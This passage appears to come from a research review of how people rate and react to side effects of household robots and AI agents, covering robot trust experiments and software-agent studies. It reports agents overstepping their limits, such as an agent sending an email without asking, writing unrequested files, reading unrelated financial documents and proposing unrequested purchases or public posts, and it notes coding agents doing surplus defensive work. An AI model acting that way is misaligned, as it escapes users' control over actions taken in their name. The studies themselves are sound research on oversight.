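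Privacy came last in those interviews, whereas the leaked secret ranked second of 20 in the questionnaire, narrowly behind the toaster. These results need not conflict, because the interviews dealt with privacy as a category of risk, while the questionnaire described a secret that had already been disclosed to a visitor in the owner's home. How people rank broad categories can depend heavily on which examples they have in mind, so a designer who needs a penalty for a particular disclosure should ask people about that disclosure.

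In *Does the appearance of a robot influence people's perception of task criticality?*, Chanseau, Dautenhahn and colleagues asked 84 people which household tasks were critical, meaning roughly that the robot must get them right, and which considerations mattered to that judgment. On a scale from 1 to 5, carrying out a task safely averaged 4.60, the task's importance 4.40 and doing it correctly 4.20, while doing it on time averaged 3.30 and how personal it was 2.51. Participants tended to rate tasks as low in criticality if they could reverse the consequences. For example, 71% rated vacuuming confetti as low, while 59.5% rated carrying crystal champagne flutes as high.

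Participants rated the importance of not breaking objects or injuring people as a single safety item, so their ratings don't show whether they put people or property first. But the study suggests a practical use for judgments of criticality. An agent could ask for detailed feedback on the flutes and much less on the confetti, as long as vacuuming has only minor side effects. If the robot vacuumed up an earring along with the confetti, a rating of the task could understate how serious that effect was.

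### A fire after ten tasks

A severity rating is more useful in practice if it predicts how people will treat the robot afterwards. Rossi and her team tested this with an online storyboard in which the participant lives with a robot called Jace. They recruited 200 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and analysed responses from the 154 who gave at most one wrong answer to four questions about the story.

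Jace performed ten tasks. In one version he made no errors. In the other four he made errors on the first three and last three tasks, and the researchers varied whether each set of errors was trivial or severe. A fire then started in the kitchen. Participants chose whether to leave it to Jace, deal with it themselves, put it out with him, or leave the house with him and call the fire brigade.

The choice depended on the version (χ² = 32.91 with 12 degrees of freedom, p = 0.001). The association was moderate, at 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most participants who had seen only trivial errors chose to fight the fire with Jace, while most who had seen six severe errors chose not to trust him.

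*A matter of consequences*, a later article by Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues, reports adjusted residuals, which measure how far each count departs from what would be expected if the version made no difference. Values beyond about ±2 are unlikely to be due to chance. After a flawless performance, the residual for leaving the fire to Jace was 3.5. After six severe errors, the residual was 2.7 for dealing with the fire alone, −2.4 for fighting it together and 0.4 for leaving it to Jace. The severe errors mainly moved people from working with the robot to working without it, and people who saw them were no less likely than average to leave the fire to Jace. The evidence for this shift is weaker than the evidence for the effect of a flawless performance, because a strict correction for testing all 20 combinations of version and choice would require a residual of about 3.

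The labels "trivial" and "severe" also don't always match the original ratings. The later article lists the washing machine full of leftovers among the small errors, although the original 50 raters had placed it among the big ones. When participants in the storyboard experiment rated Jace's errors themselves, they gave this one 4.49, more than a point below the earlier 5.58, but ranked the others much as the first group had. This discrepancy probably weakened the contrast between the versions, so it doesn't undermine the finding that severe errors reduce trust more. But it shows that one group's average rating for an incident may not hold for another group that encounters it in a different setting, even when the general order does.

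The evidence on timing is thin. The researchers expected late severe errors to do more damage, because people would have no time to recover their trust. Participants' choices instead showed slightly more trust in Jace when his severe errors came last, but the 2018 article reports that the difference was not statistically significant. The summary of the later article still lists the greater impact of early severe errors as a finding, drawing also on a three-week study of six people with a real robot. Morales and colleagues repeat this claim when they describe the storyboard, but warn that responses to an online story may not predict behaviour under real risk. This experiment is not enough reason for a designer to raise the penalty for early side effects.

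Participants' choices in the fire varied with how agreeable and conscientious they were, and those who generally believed in other people's benevolence were more likely to trust Jace. These few positive results came from a large number of tests and had p values between 0.014 and 0.042, so some may be due to chance.

Other evidence suggests that people's opinion of a robot doesn't simply fall as its failures become more serious. In *Take One For the Team*, participants tried to escape from a locked room with Pepper, a remotely controlled humanoid robot. At the end, the robot either followed instructions, failed harmlessly or failed in a way that lost the game. Participants' ratings of the robot's warmth, competence and discomfort did not differ between the three conditions. Those who saw the harmless failure did have less faith in how robust the robot would be in future escape rooms, and this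 is the only loss of faith the study reports. Opinions of a robot may therefore not reveal how serious an outcome was, so it is better to ask about the outcome itself.

### Betting on a robot that threw away a thermos

Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, gave 326 people online a financial reason to judge a robot accurately, which questionnaires lack. A person secretly controlled the robot, an arm that had to put a plastic water bottle in the trash. Before each of three videos, participants staked $2 of their $10 payment on either the robot or a coin toss, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers combined the two answers into a score they call perceived reliability, which runs from −5 (very confident in the coin) to 5 (very confident in the robot).

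The researchers classified the robot's failures as slips, lapses or mistakes, following research on human error. In a slip, the plan is right but the movement fails. In a lapse, the robot starts on the right plan but loses it partway through. In a mistake, the plan itself is wrong. The 11 conditions differed in what the first video showed. Five each showed a different failure, five showed the same failures followed immediately by success, and one showed only success. The next two videos always showed success.

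The table gives the average change in score after each failure without a recovery. The last column shows what each failure would cost the owner of the objects.

| What the robot did | Type | Change in score | Loss to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle without gripping it | Slip | −3.40 | None |
| Moved to the bottle and froze for 15 seconds | Lapse | −2.46 | None, apart from time |
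| Put a marker in a mug | Mistake | −1.68 | None |
| Put a stapler in the trash | Mistake | −0.67 | A stapler |
| Put a reusable thermos in the trash | Mistake | +0.19 | A thermos |

The two failures in which the robot threw away useful property lowered its perceived reliability the least. When people rate reliability, they predict whether the robot will do the job next time, and a robot that drops a stapler neatly into the bin has at least shown that it can pick things up. One participant trusted the robot to move things but doubted that it would choose the right item. An agent that measured its side effects by the drop in perceived reliability would therefore learn to avoid clumsy grips but pay little attention to what it throws away.

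The differences between the five failures are uncertain. Each average has a standard error of 0.8 to 0.9, and the overall comparison gave p = 0.034, which rose to 0.068 after correction for the study's three planned tests. The researchers call this weak evidence. The gap between the slip and the thermos is almost three times its standard error, but the gap between the marker and the thermos is about one and a half times its standard error. The data are consistent with mistakes reducing confidence less than slips and lapses do, but they don't establish an order among the mistakes.

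Of the participants who saw the robot put the thermos in the trash, 42% said it had moved the plastic bottle there, although the bottle was still on the table. Violette and colleagues had planned the thermos as their only mistake, and added the stapler and the marker after finding that many participants didn't recognise it as one. They suggest that people may judge a mistake more kindly when the object resembles the right one, as a thermos does because it also holds drinks, or when the object ends up in the right place. Either would make the thermos easy to mistake for a success, since viewers saw a drink container go smoothly into the bin, as they expected. The stapler went into the same bin but did not look like a bottle.

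These viewers were watching a short video of a single action and had to answer questions about it. If a robot at home threw out a thermos in this way, an owner who only glanced over might approve the action, and the learning procedure would record a penalty of zero. The same owner would probably rate "your robot throws away your thermos" as fairly serious in a questionnaire. Raters don't have to notice the effect themselves when a written scenario describes it, so a high severity rating is no evidence that people would report the effect when it happened.

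Some participants also misread the cause of failures. The researchers asked whether the robot had physical difficulty moving the bottle, which they meant to be true only of the slip. Of the participants, 29% gave an answer that didn't match what they had seen, mostly by treating lapses and mistakes as physical trouble. An agent that asks people why an effect occurred may therefore get poor guidance about what to change.

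Confidence recovered quickly. If the robot succeeded right after failing, participants' scores rose about as much as after a plain success. After two more successful videos, 95% of all participants bet on the robot with a confidence of at least 3, though those who had first seen only a failure still averaged lower (3.88) than the rest (4.58). This recovery could mislead an agent about side effects, since people regain confidence after seeing two bottles binned correctly even though the thermos is still lost.

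Participants earned money on their bets by predicting what the researchers would count as success, which may differ from what the participants would accept at home. Since 94% of them classified the video as the researchers did, the difference probably had little effect on the overall averages. But the disagreements were concentrated in the thermos condition, where the difference matters most.

### Harm done by a machine or by a person

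Participants in all these studies were asked about a robot, so their answers may reflect a reaction to the robot as well as to the harm. Researchers can separate the two by describing the same event to two groups, with a person responsible in one version and a machine in the other. Malle and colleagues made this kind of comparison with a moral dilemma. According to Chanseau and colleagues' summary, people blamed a robot more for failing to act than for acting, but blamed a human more for acting. People also judged a mechanical-looking robot differently from a human-looking one, even when the descriptions were otherwise identical.

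Blaming a robot in a moral dilemma is quite different from rating the severity of a wet wall, but if the pattern carries over to household accidents, a scenario's wording can change its rating. "Your robot forgets to turn off the cooker" describes a failure to act, the kind for which Malle's participants blamed robots more. "Your robot leaves a hot cooker beside a towel" describes an action with much the same danger. "Forgets" also suggests that the robot neglected a duty, and raters who see the label "error" learn that something went wrong before they have judged the result.

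Some people read motives into what they saw. Violette and colleagues report that a few of those who watched the marker go into the mug thought the robot was disobeying. Some storyboard participants accused Jace of starting the kitchen fire, which was not in the story. If such people then rate how severe the event was, they are probably punishing the supposed motive as part of their rating.

A survey can reduce this problem by first asking about the state of the world, for example "The vase in your hall is broken. How serious is that?", and then asking separately how much the robot is to blame. The robot's penalty should reflect both answers, because an owner may mind a breakage more when a robot causes it than when a guest does. With separate answers, the designer can see how much of the penalty comes from the loss of the vase and how much from the fact that a robot broke it. Penalties based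 on judgments of human accidents would leave out the second part, which might raise or lower the total.

The robot's exact appearance seems to matter less. Chanseau and colleagues showed each participant one of four pictures. Three each showed a different robot, and the fourth showed one of these robots with a robot vacuum cleaner. Ratings of criticality differed significantly between the pictures for only two of 18 tasks, carrying the champagne flutes and reading out a recipe. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 18 tests.

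### From an order of harms to a penalty

Designers can use average ratings to rank errors roughly, with a phone in the toaster worse than a stain on the carpet, and a stain worse than a wrong puzzle piece. This ranking is enough when the robot must choose between two single effects and either choice would set back its task equally, but not when it must add effects together, as both the weighted rule and the slack rule require.

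Suppose one plan brings the wrong puzzle piece three times and another puts a phone in the toaster once. With the published averages as penalties, the totals are

3 × 2.56 = 7.68 for the puzzle pieces, against 6.18 for the phone

so the robot toasts the phone. But the scale could just as well have run from 0 to 6. Every rating would then be one point lower, the raters' opinions would be the same, and the totals would be

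3 × 1.56 = 4.68 for the puzzle pieces, against 5.18 for the phone

and the robot would bring the wrong pieces. The numbering of the scale, which the researchers chose for convenience, would decide what happens to the phone. To avoid this, a survey has to ask about quantities directly, for example how many wrong pieces would be as bad as one ruined phone.

Like the 2021 surveys, the questionnaire left out how often an effect occurs and what the owner gets in return. People who rated the burned T-shirt did not know whether the robot burned shirts often or rarely. One participant asked the researcher how much she had paid for the robot, because she would have been less tolerant of its errors if it had been very expensive.

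## Experiments in which a real robot causes damage or risk

People who read about a burned T-shirt can only rate it, but people who see a real robot break something can also step back, intervene or carry on as before. Researchers can then compare what these people do with what they say.

### A robot that packs groceries

Morales and colleagues had 64 people stand, one at a time, across a table from a Baxter, an industrial robot larger than most humans, while it packed 11 grocery items into a bag. The robot packed eight items correctly and failed on the sixth, ninth and eleventh. One failure damaged property, one seemed to put the participant at risk, and one did no harm but gave the participant a chance to help. The researchers varied four things:

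| What varied | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to property | Crushes a bag of crisps | Pushes the bag of groceries off the table |
| Risk to the person | Throws a foam potato past the person's left shoulder | Swings its arm, holding a cereal box, close to the person |
| Order of failures | Needs help at item 6, damage at 9, risk at 11 | Risk at item 6, damage at 9, needs help at 11 |
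| Robot's face | Screen shows happy, angry, surprised and sad faces | Screen stays dark |

These combine into 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 conditions, with four people in each.

The experimenter told participants that they could help the robot if it needed help, then left them alone with it behind a curtain. They could help when the robot tried to pick up a small cereal box. On its first attempt it closed its gripper just above the box, and on its second it lifted the box 10 cm and dropped it. The third attempt succeeded only if the participant had placed the box under or in the gripper, which meant reaching into the space where the arm moved.

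Of these failures, crushing the crisps is the closest to a pure side effect, because the robot spoiled something while doing its job. Pushing the bag off the table was also a task error, since it undid the packing, and dropping the cereal box was only a task error. The experiment therefore tests whether damage and danger make people less willing to help with an ordinary error.

### Who helped

Of the 32 people who had the chance to help before they saw any harm, 26 (81.3%) did, compared with 19 of the 32 (59.4%) who had the chance afterwards. The researchers report p = 0.0497 from a one-sided test, which looks only for a fall in helping. A two-sided test, which also allows for a rise, would give about 0.10. If one more person had helped after seeing the harm, the one-sided p-value would have been about 0.08. The true fall could be anything from almost nothing to more than 40 percentage points.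 The study would have needed about 65 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of the observed size with a two-sided test.

The two groups differed in more than their exposure to harm. People in the second group reached the cereal box at the end, when the experimenter had already come back twice to lay out more groceries, each time after a failure. Some of them may have been waiting for her to come back again. A third group that saw ten items packed safely before the cereal box would have shown how much of the decline came from the harm itself.

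Most of the fall in helping came from people who had seen the groceries land on the floor. Only 7 of those 16 helped, compared with 12 of the 16 who had seen the crushed crisps. Everyone in both groups had also faced the potato or the swinging arm, so people who had experienced a threat but only minor damage helped almost as often (75%) as people who had seen no harm at all. We would expect the difference between the two groups if the amount of damage mattered, but with groups this small, a difference that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time. Each single condition had only four people, so one person's decision moves the rate of helping by 25 percentage points. That is too few people to tell whether, for example, an angry face makes a thrown potato worse.

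### What the grocery participants said

Participants filled in the main questionnaire at the end, after all of them had seen both damage and a threat, so the study can compare ratings between two kinds of damage but not between damage and no damage. People who saw the crisps crushed rated the robot as more predictable than people who saw the bag fall (6.44 against 5.41 out of 10). They also counted on it more to do its job (6.52 against 5.31) and had more faith that it would cope in future (5.41 against 4.12). The two groups did not differ significantly when asked directly how much they trusted the robot.

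The questionnaire had 26 questions. Comparing the answers to each question across the four factors that varied would make 104 comparisons, and about five would be significant by chance alone. Three related answers that point the same way are better evidence than one, but Morales and colleagues describe their statistics as informative rather than conclusive.

Four of the statements were about danger, such as "I felt physically threatened by the robot". The answers did not differ significantly between conditions, which could mean that everybody felt safe or that everybody felt threatened. Participants' movements are easier to interpret, since 53 of the 64 visibly moved away from the robot when it threw the potato or swung its arm. Movement is a useful measure of perceived danger, but not of reactions to damage that poses no physical threat, such as a wet wall or a stained carpet.

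When asked, 17 people said the robot's failure had discouraged them from helping. But 11 of them (65%) did help, compared with 34 of the other 47 (72%). The comparison is imperfect because some of the 17 may have had their chance to help before the robot did any harm. Still, it gives little reason to think that people who say a failure discouraged them will act differently from people who don't.

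Participants' explanations suggest why. One helped because the task mattered most. Another thought a robot still in testing was bound to make mistakes and would fail without help. Neither explanation implies that crushing the crisps was acceptable. One person who felt discouraged was wary of the robot's reach and "ready to dodge any more projectiles".

### Orange juice on a plant

*Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people would cause damage themselves if a robot asked them to. Forty people came, one at a time, to a house that the University of Hertfordshire keeps for robot experiments. In the study's scenario, they were visiting a friend for lunch, but the friend was out and a robot received them. The robot worked properly for some participants, while for others it carried out a different command from the one they had selected and sometimes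 drove the wrong way.

The robot then made four odd requests, which the same researchers describe in a follow-up, *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots*. It asked the visitor to throw away a pile of unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, pick up the friend's laptop and look up a recipe, and log in with the friend's password, which it supplied.

In *Effects of Faults, Experience, and Personality on Trust in a Robot Co-Worker* (2017), people who met a faulty robot rated it as less trustworthy, helpful, effective, reliable and competent than people who met a working robot rated theirs. But both groups were about equally willing to do what the robot asked.

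The University of Hertfordshire's press release *With robot helpers entering our homes in the not-too-distant future* reports that 89.4% of participants followed the instructions. That can't be a share of the 40 participants, because 89.4% of 40 is 35.8. The figure probably means that participants complied with 143 of the 160 requests (four to each person), which would leave only 17 refusals. Since 27 people poured the juice on the plant, 13 of the refusals would be for that request and only four for the other 120.

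Salem and colleagues found that whether people could undo the effects of a request significantly influenced their willingness to comply. For example, a visitor can retrieve letters from the bin but can't remove orange juice from soil. In the questionnaire about described household errors, however, reversibility explained the severity ratings poorly. People may consider whether an action can be undone mainly when they are about to carry it out.

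Reversibility probably isn't the whole explanation either. Changing the friend's password wouldn't take back anything a visitor had already read, yet hardly anyone refused to log in. The plant was also the only living thing on the list and the only item that participants would visibly spoil on the spot. Four requests are too few to separate these explanations. Software experiments can separate them more cleanly by offering the same action with and without a way to undo it.

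In their written explanations, 26 of the 40 participants (65%) said they had simply followed instructions, which the researchers call "autopilot mode". Six (15%) expressed regret, including one who thought in hindsight that the letters should not have gone in the bin. Their actions alone would not have revealed this, as with the student who told an agent to send an email.

The experiment is limited as evidence about tolerance because the property belonged to an imaginary friend. Participants lost nothing when juice was poured on the plant, and they might have protected their own plants and letters more carefully.

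### Three weeks with a robot that left the gas on

Studying how reactions develop takes more than one visit. Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating people's perceptions of trust in a robot*, used the same house to observe six people twice a week for three weeks. Participants imagined living there with a Care-O-bot 4, a robot that served drinks, played games and helped with puzzles.

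The robot behaved badly on one of the six days, the first for three participants and the last for the other three. It asked for personal information, revealed private information to a visitor (an actor) and apparently left the gas on, which participants learned when the experimenter rushed into the kitchen. The other sessions went smoothly. At the end, the robot announced a fire in the garage, with a red light and an alarm, and participants chose what to do.

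All three people who saw the errors on the last day relied on the robot. Two left the fire to it, and one wanted to deal with the fire together with it. None of the three who saw the errors on the first day relied on the robot. One did not trust it, and two trusted neither the robot nor themselves. This is surprising, because the last-day group had only just learned about the gas, while the first-day group had since had five faultless sessions. Rossi and colleagues conclude that people form their judgment of a robot early and that early errors do more harm than later ones.

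Six people are too few to establish that. They can be divided between two conditions of three in 20 ways, and two of those put everyone who relied on the robot in one condition and everyone who didn't in the other. Even the most extreme result would therefore occur by chance one time in ten. The article also reverses the numbering of the two conditions between describing the design and reporting the results, so readers have to use the wording to tell which is which. In the grocery experiment, the order of the failures made almost no difference to people's ratings.

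The house study tests the timing of errors more than their repetition. All the severe errors fell on one day, and nobody found the gas on twice, so the study can't show whether owners mind a side effect such as a wet wall more when it keeps happening, or get used to it. It does hint that some side effects stay in people's minds for a long time. The viewers who bet on a robot's success mostly regained their confidence after two good videos, but in the house study five good sessions were not enough to restore the confidence of the three people who had started badly.

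At the end, the robot asked whether it had made any errors, and participants answered on its tablet that it had made none. When the researchers asked them to rate the errors, however, they ranked the severe ones as severe. Rossi and colleagues attribute the difference to a reluctance to criticise the robot in its presence. Participants may also have understood an "error" as a technical fault, which a leaked secret is not. This is the most useful result for designers because, in either case, a robot that collected its own approval feedback would have recorded no objection to the gas.

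Researchers can measure this reluctance by having participants judge the robot twice. In *Believing in BERT* (2016), a robot that had fumbled an egg asked participants directly whether it had done well and whether it had got the job. Afterwards, they chose one of several versions of the robot for the job. If a participant told a robot it had the job but then chose a different version, the first answer was probably politeness.

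### Politeness and the laboratory

People may obey and help these robots only because they are taking part in an experiment. They may want to be polite, do what seems expected, and assume that a university would not let anyone get hurt. There is good evidence for this. In the orange juice study, 8 of the 40 participants mentioned the experiment when explaining their actions, and Salem and colleagues suspect that more had it in mind. In the grocery study, 31 of the 64 participants believed that the failures were not accidental, and another 16 were unsure. It is also reasonable for participants to assume they are safe, because an ethics board is unlikely to approve an experiment with serious risks.

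This objection explains the high level of compliance better than the differences between requests. If participants had only been obeying, they would have poured the juice on the plant as readily as they threw away the letters. We can therefore infer little from the 89.4% figure about what people would do at home, but their reluctance to spoil the plant is more likely to carry over to that setting.

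Outside the laboratory, Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017), in *Piggybacking Robots*, had a robot ask passers-by to let it into a locked student dormitory. Only 3 of 16 people who were alone let it in, but 10 of 14 groups did. The low rate among individuals suggests that the laboratory does raise compliance, although letting an unknown robot into a building is more serious than throwing away letters. The high rate among groups shows that people can be very compliant without having signed up for a study.

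If people put up with a side effect only out of politeness, their behaviour would be poor evidence that they accept it. An owner at home has no experimenter to please but may have other reasons to keep the robot, such as what it cost or a dislike of cleaning. Despite what the Baxter had done, 40 of the 64 participants said they would want a robot to help in everyday life. Four of the six people in the house study wanted the Care-O-bot as a companion.

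Continued use does reveal something about the penalty. If the alternative is to have no robot at all, an owner who weighs the two will keep it as long as

V − P > 0

where V is the value of its work and P is the total penalty for its side effects, in the same units. Keeping the robot therefore shows only that P is smaller than V. If the robot saves its owner an hour of cleaning a week, she might mind the wet walls as much as 50 minutes of extra work and still keep it. This gives an upper limit on the penalty, whereas the willingness to pay $10 for a protective sheet gave a lower one.

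None of these experiments let participants choose between a robot that causes a side effect and a slower one that avoids it. A choice experiment of this kind could show where the penalty lies between these limits. The grocery study, for instance, could have offered a second robot that never crushed the crisps but took longer to pack the bag.

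## Controlled experiments with software agents

Software makes it easier to vary one thing at a time. A researcher can give every participant the same extra file or the same faulty line of code, while a log records what the agent did and what the participant checked. Some experiments study tolerance by asking people about actions they know the agent took or proposes to take. In others, researchers plant a fault without telling participants and measure the share who find it.

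### Five tasks for OpenClaw

In the experiment by Pochampally and colleagues, 20 computer science undergraduates used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine and can read and write files, run commands and send messages. All of them had used ChatGPT, but none had used an agent with such a wide range of actions. The researchers filled the agent's folders with invented documents and connected it to a test email account. They labelled each task by how private its information was, how much was at stake and whether its outcome was reversible. The last three columns give the students' average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

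| Task | Privacy | Stakes | Label | Success | Trust | Wish for approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | Low | Low | Reversible | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Draft and send an email to a professor | Moderate | Moderate | Irreversible | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | Low | Moderate | Reversible | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | Low | Reversible | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
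| Check an assignment before submission | Moderate | High | Irreversible | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The email stands out from the other tasks. A Friedman test, which compares how the same people rank several conditions, showed that both trust (χ² = 16.08 with 4 degrees of freedom, p = 0.003) and the wish for approval (χ² = 34.95, p < 0.001) differed between the tasks. The effect size, Kendall's W, runs from 0, when people's rankings have nothing in common, to 1, when they are identical. It was 0.20 for trust and 0.44 for approval, so the students agreed more about when the agent should ask for approval than about when they trusted it.

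After correction for multiple tests, the students' wish to be asked for approval was stronger for the email than for any other task. They trusted the agent less with the email than with the deadline, the internships and the submission check, but the paper reports no significant difference in trust between the email and the schedule. Their ratings of how much supervision the agent needed, how well they understood what it would do and how much they wanted to check the result did not differ significantly between tasks. They seem to have wanted to be asked once before the email went out rather than to supervise the agent more closely throughout.

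Pochampally and colleagues conclude that users often tolerate imperfect output but not unauthorized action. The experiment hardly tested tolerance for imperfect output, because the students rated the output of four tasks at 4.30 or higher. The evidence on unauthorized action comes mainly from written comments. After each task, students named its most confusing or risky aspect, and for the email task all 20 mentioned that the agent had sent the email without asking. Because they had to name something, their answers show that they agreed on the biggest risk, but not that all 20 regretted the email.

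The researchers had no scale for delegation regret. They inferred it from students who rated the output as successful but expressed discomfort in their comments. The 4.65 measures how much students wanted the agent to ask them first, and those who wanted this might still have said yes.

### The file nobody asked for

The agent wrote a schedule file without mentioning it, which is a clearer side effect than the email. Eight of the 20 students wrote that the file surprised them. With so few participants, the share among similar students in general could be anywhere from about 22% to 61%. The other 12 may not have noticed the file, or may have found something else more worth mentioning.

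The surprise hardly shows in the ratings. Trust for the schedule task was 3.85 and the wish for approval 2.55, close to those for tasks where the students reported no such surprise. An agent that learned from these ratings would conclude that writing the file was acceptable. One explanation is that the students minded the file only a little. Another is that each rating covered the whole task, so a useful schedule outweighed an unwanted file.

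Pochampally and colleagues attribute the discomfort to the agent's silence, not to the file itself. If they are right, an agent would avoid the penalty by mentioning the file in one line of text. They recommend a running log of the files the agent touches. But the study's screen already listed the agent's file operations in a terminal window beside the chat, so a log alone may not be enough.

Several students also worried that the agent had read financial documents unrelated to the question while looking for the tuition deadline. This also fits the definition of a side effect, although nothing in the folder changed. A penalty that counts only changes to a user's files would miss it.

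### Does irreversibility explain the reaction to the email?

The paper's main explanation for the reaction to the email is that the action was irreversible and visible to someone else. It contrasts the email with the submission check, which had higher stakes but got the lowest wish for approval of all five tasks. (The text gives that place to the internship comparison, but the published averages are 2.50 for the internships and 2.40 for the submission check.)

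The contrast doesn't isolate irreversibility, because the researchers labelled both tasks irreversible. The label fits the submission check poorly: a student can't take back a submitted assignment, but the agent only identified the right file and left the student to submit it. If we relabel that task as reversible, the email becomes the only irreversible action in the experiment, and any other feature unique to the email could explain the reaction equally well.

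The email also had the lowest success rating, 3.70, so some students may have trusted the agent less because they thought the email was mediocre. Doubts about quality may also explain why students wanted to approve it. The student who wanted a guardrail even after telling the agent to send the email explained that there might have been some context to add or leave out. That student saw approval as a chance to improve the output, so it is hard to separate objections to the agent's authority from objections to the quality of its work.

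The participants had also asked for the email to be sent, so they may have objected to a missing step in how the agent carried out their request. Their reaction to something they never requested could be stronger or weaker. Finally, every student did the tasks in the same order, with the email second. The email task was the first time most of them had seen an agent of this kind do anything with consequences, so novelty may have caused some of their alarm.

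Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that the email and the submission check differ in several respects at once. They claim only that high stakes alone don't produce the reaction, and they propose a factorial experiment that varies reversibility and visibility to others independently while keeping the stakes constant. Such an experiment might have four versions of the agent's action:

| | Affects only the user | Reaches someone else |
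|---|---|---|
| The user can undo it | Moves a draft to the trash | Sends an email that the user can recall for an hour |
| The user can't undo it | Deletes the draft permanently | Sends the email immediately |

If irreversibility matters in itself, the wish for approval should be stronger for irreversible actions (bottom row) in both columns. If reaching someone else matters, it should be stronger for actions that do so (right column) in both rows. The paper's explanation combines the two and predicts a sharp rise only at the bottom right. Adding a version of each action that the user didn't request would show how much the request matters.

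### Unrequested actions on a travel day

A later experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), provides part of this comparison. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group had to allow or deny every action. A second group decided only on those that an AI model had flagged. People in the third group first set their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each, and then decided on any actions their rules left to them.

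| Unrequested action | Approved by people asked about every action | Approved by people whose own rule was "ask" |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 61% |
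| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 48% |

Irreversibility does not explain the order. Nobody can take back a phone call, yet 30 of the 34 people in the first group approved it. Only 12 approved the permanent deletion, but the same number approved the insurance, which a customer could probably cancel. The public post was the least popular, although the user could delete it later, after some people had read it. Perhaps people are most protective of what others see in their name, which would fit both the post and the email to the professor. The evidence is weak, since only five fewer people approved the post than the deletion.

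The two experiments also measure different things. Yan's participants judged an action from a description before it happened, while the students reacted to an email that had already been sent. Nobody in the simulation could lose money or files, so people may have approved more freely than they would at home.

The airport call shows why an unrequested action isn't automatically a side effect. Under Yan's definition, the call is overreach because the task didn't require it, but most participants evidently welcomed it. An agent that treated every unrequested action as undesirable would stop making such calls.

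Approval also depended heavily on how the system asked. For all seven actions, people who had written their own rules were more likely to approve than people who were asked about everything. Part of the gap comes from selection, because anyone who had chosen "never" for a category did not see its actions. But even with those automatic blocks counted as refusals and automatic executions as approvals, 60% of the unrequested actions went ahead in the rules group, compared with 40% in the group asked about everything. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, since the rules group answered fewer questions (about 11 each, compared with 18). Yan says that the experiment can't identify the cause. For designers, the result means that a user's willingness to approve a given action isn't fixed, even within a single session.

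### Surplus work in code

Programmers meet many side effects of this kind because coding agents often do more than their instructions require. *ParanoiaEval* (2026) is a benchmark of unnecessary defensive work, in which an agent guards against risks more than the task requires, for example by testing too widely. In its study, developers rated runs with such work 1.27 points lower on a five-point satisfaction scale, and would have accepted the output unchanged in 38% of those runs, compared with 78% of the others. These effects are large for work that leaves the main task intact, but they may be somewhat inflated because an agent that does surplus work may also do worse in other respects.

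*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), another benchmark for coding agents, found unrequested test and draft scripts in up to 79% of runs on system tasks and up to about 10% of runs on coding tasks, though most agents will have had lower rates. The usual evaluation, which tests whether an agent completed its task, does not reveal these files.

*When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports that agents at that time typically ran from start to finish without stopping, and that people inspected only the final result. Under this arrangement, people can object to a side effect only if they find it afterwards.

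### Code that passes its checks

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured how often people notice a problem without being alerted to it. They had 36 people who knew Python complete six short tasks with a coding agent whose output the researchers controlled. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it had a visible defect that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it had a silent defect that the checks did not catch. The researchers gave participants a written list of requirements and warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent before handing the work over.

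Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result (39%). The fix rate varied widely between tasks, but participants' average confidence that their solution met every requirement (rated from 1 to 5) hardly varied.

| What the code was for | Silent defect | Fixed | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping classes in a room's timetable | Also merges classes that are back to back | 1 of 12 (8%) | 4.08 |
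| Listing who attended each class | Drops people from their second class | 3 of 12 (25%) | 4.08 |
| Reporting the current status of machines | Uses the first reading listed, not the latest | 4 of 12 (33%) | 4.00 |
| Ordering a waiting list | Uses the first request listed, not the earliest | 5 of 11 (45%) | 4.27 |
| Merging duplicate tags | Ends up treating "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 (50%) | 3.83 |
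| Adding up charges and refunds | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 (75%) | 4.50 |

Counting only repairs can understate detection, because a participant may notice a defect but fail to fix it. The researchers traced each attempt through the logs and found four such cases. If everyone who repaired a defect had also noticed it, the detection rate was 32 of 71, or 45%, and the miss rate was 55%.

The paper gives no comparable figure for the visible defects, and one would mean little because participants had to make the checks pass before they could move on.

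### Where the checking went wrong

In 65 of the 71 cases where participants missed a defect, they had done more than the compulsory checks. In 23 cases, the extra checks were too general to help, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to review its own work. In another five, participants tested for a plausible risk unrelated to the actual defect. In five more, they produced output that exposed the defect but did not realise what it meant.

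Participants could find the refund defect only by entering a charge and an equal refund and seeing that the balance wasn't zero. Running the code with a cancelled charge would have given the right answer, so anyone who tried only that would have felt reassured.

More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Participants who called themselves beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience of using AI agents made no measurable difference.

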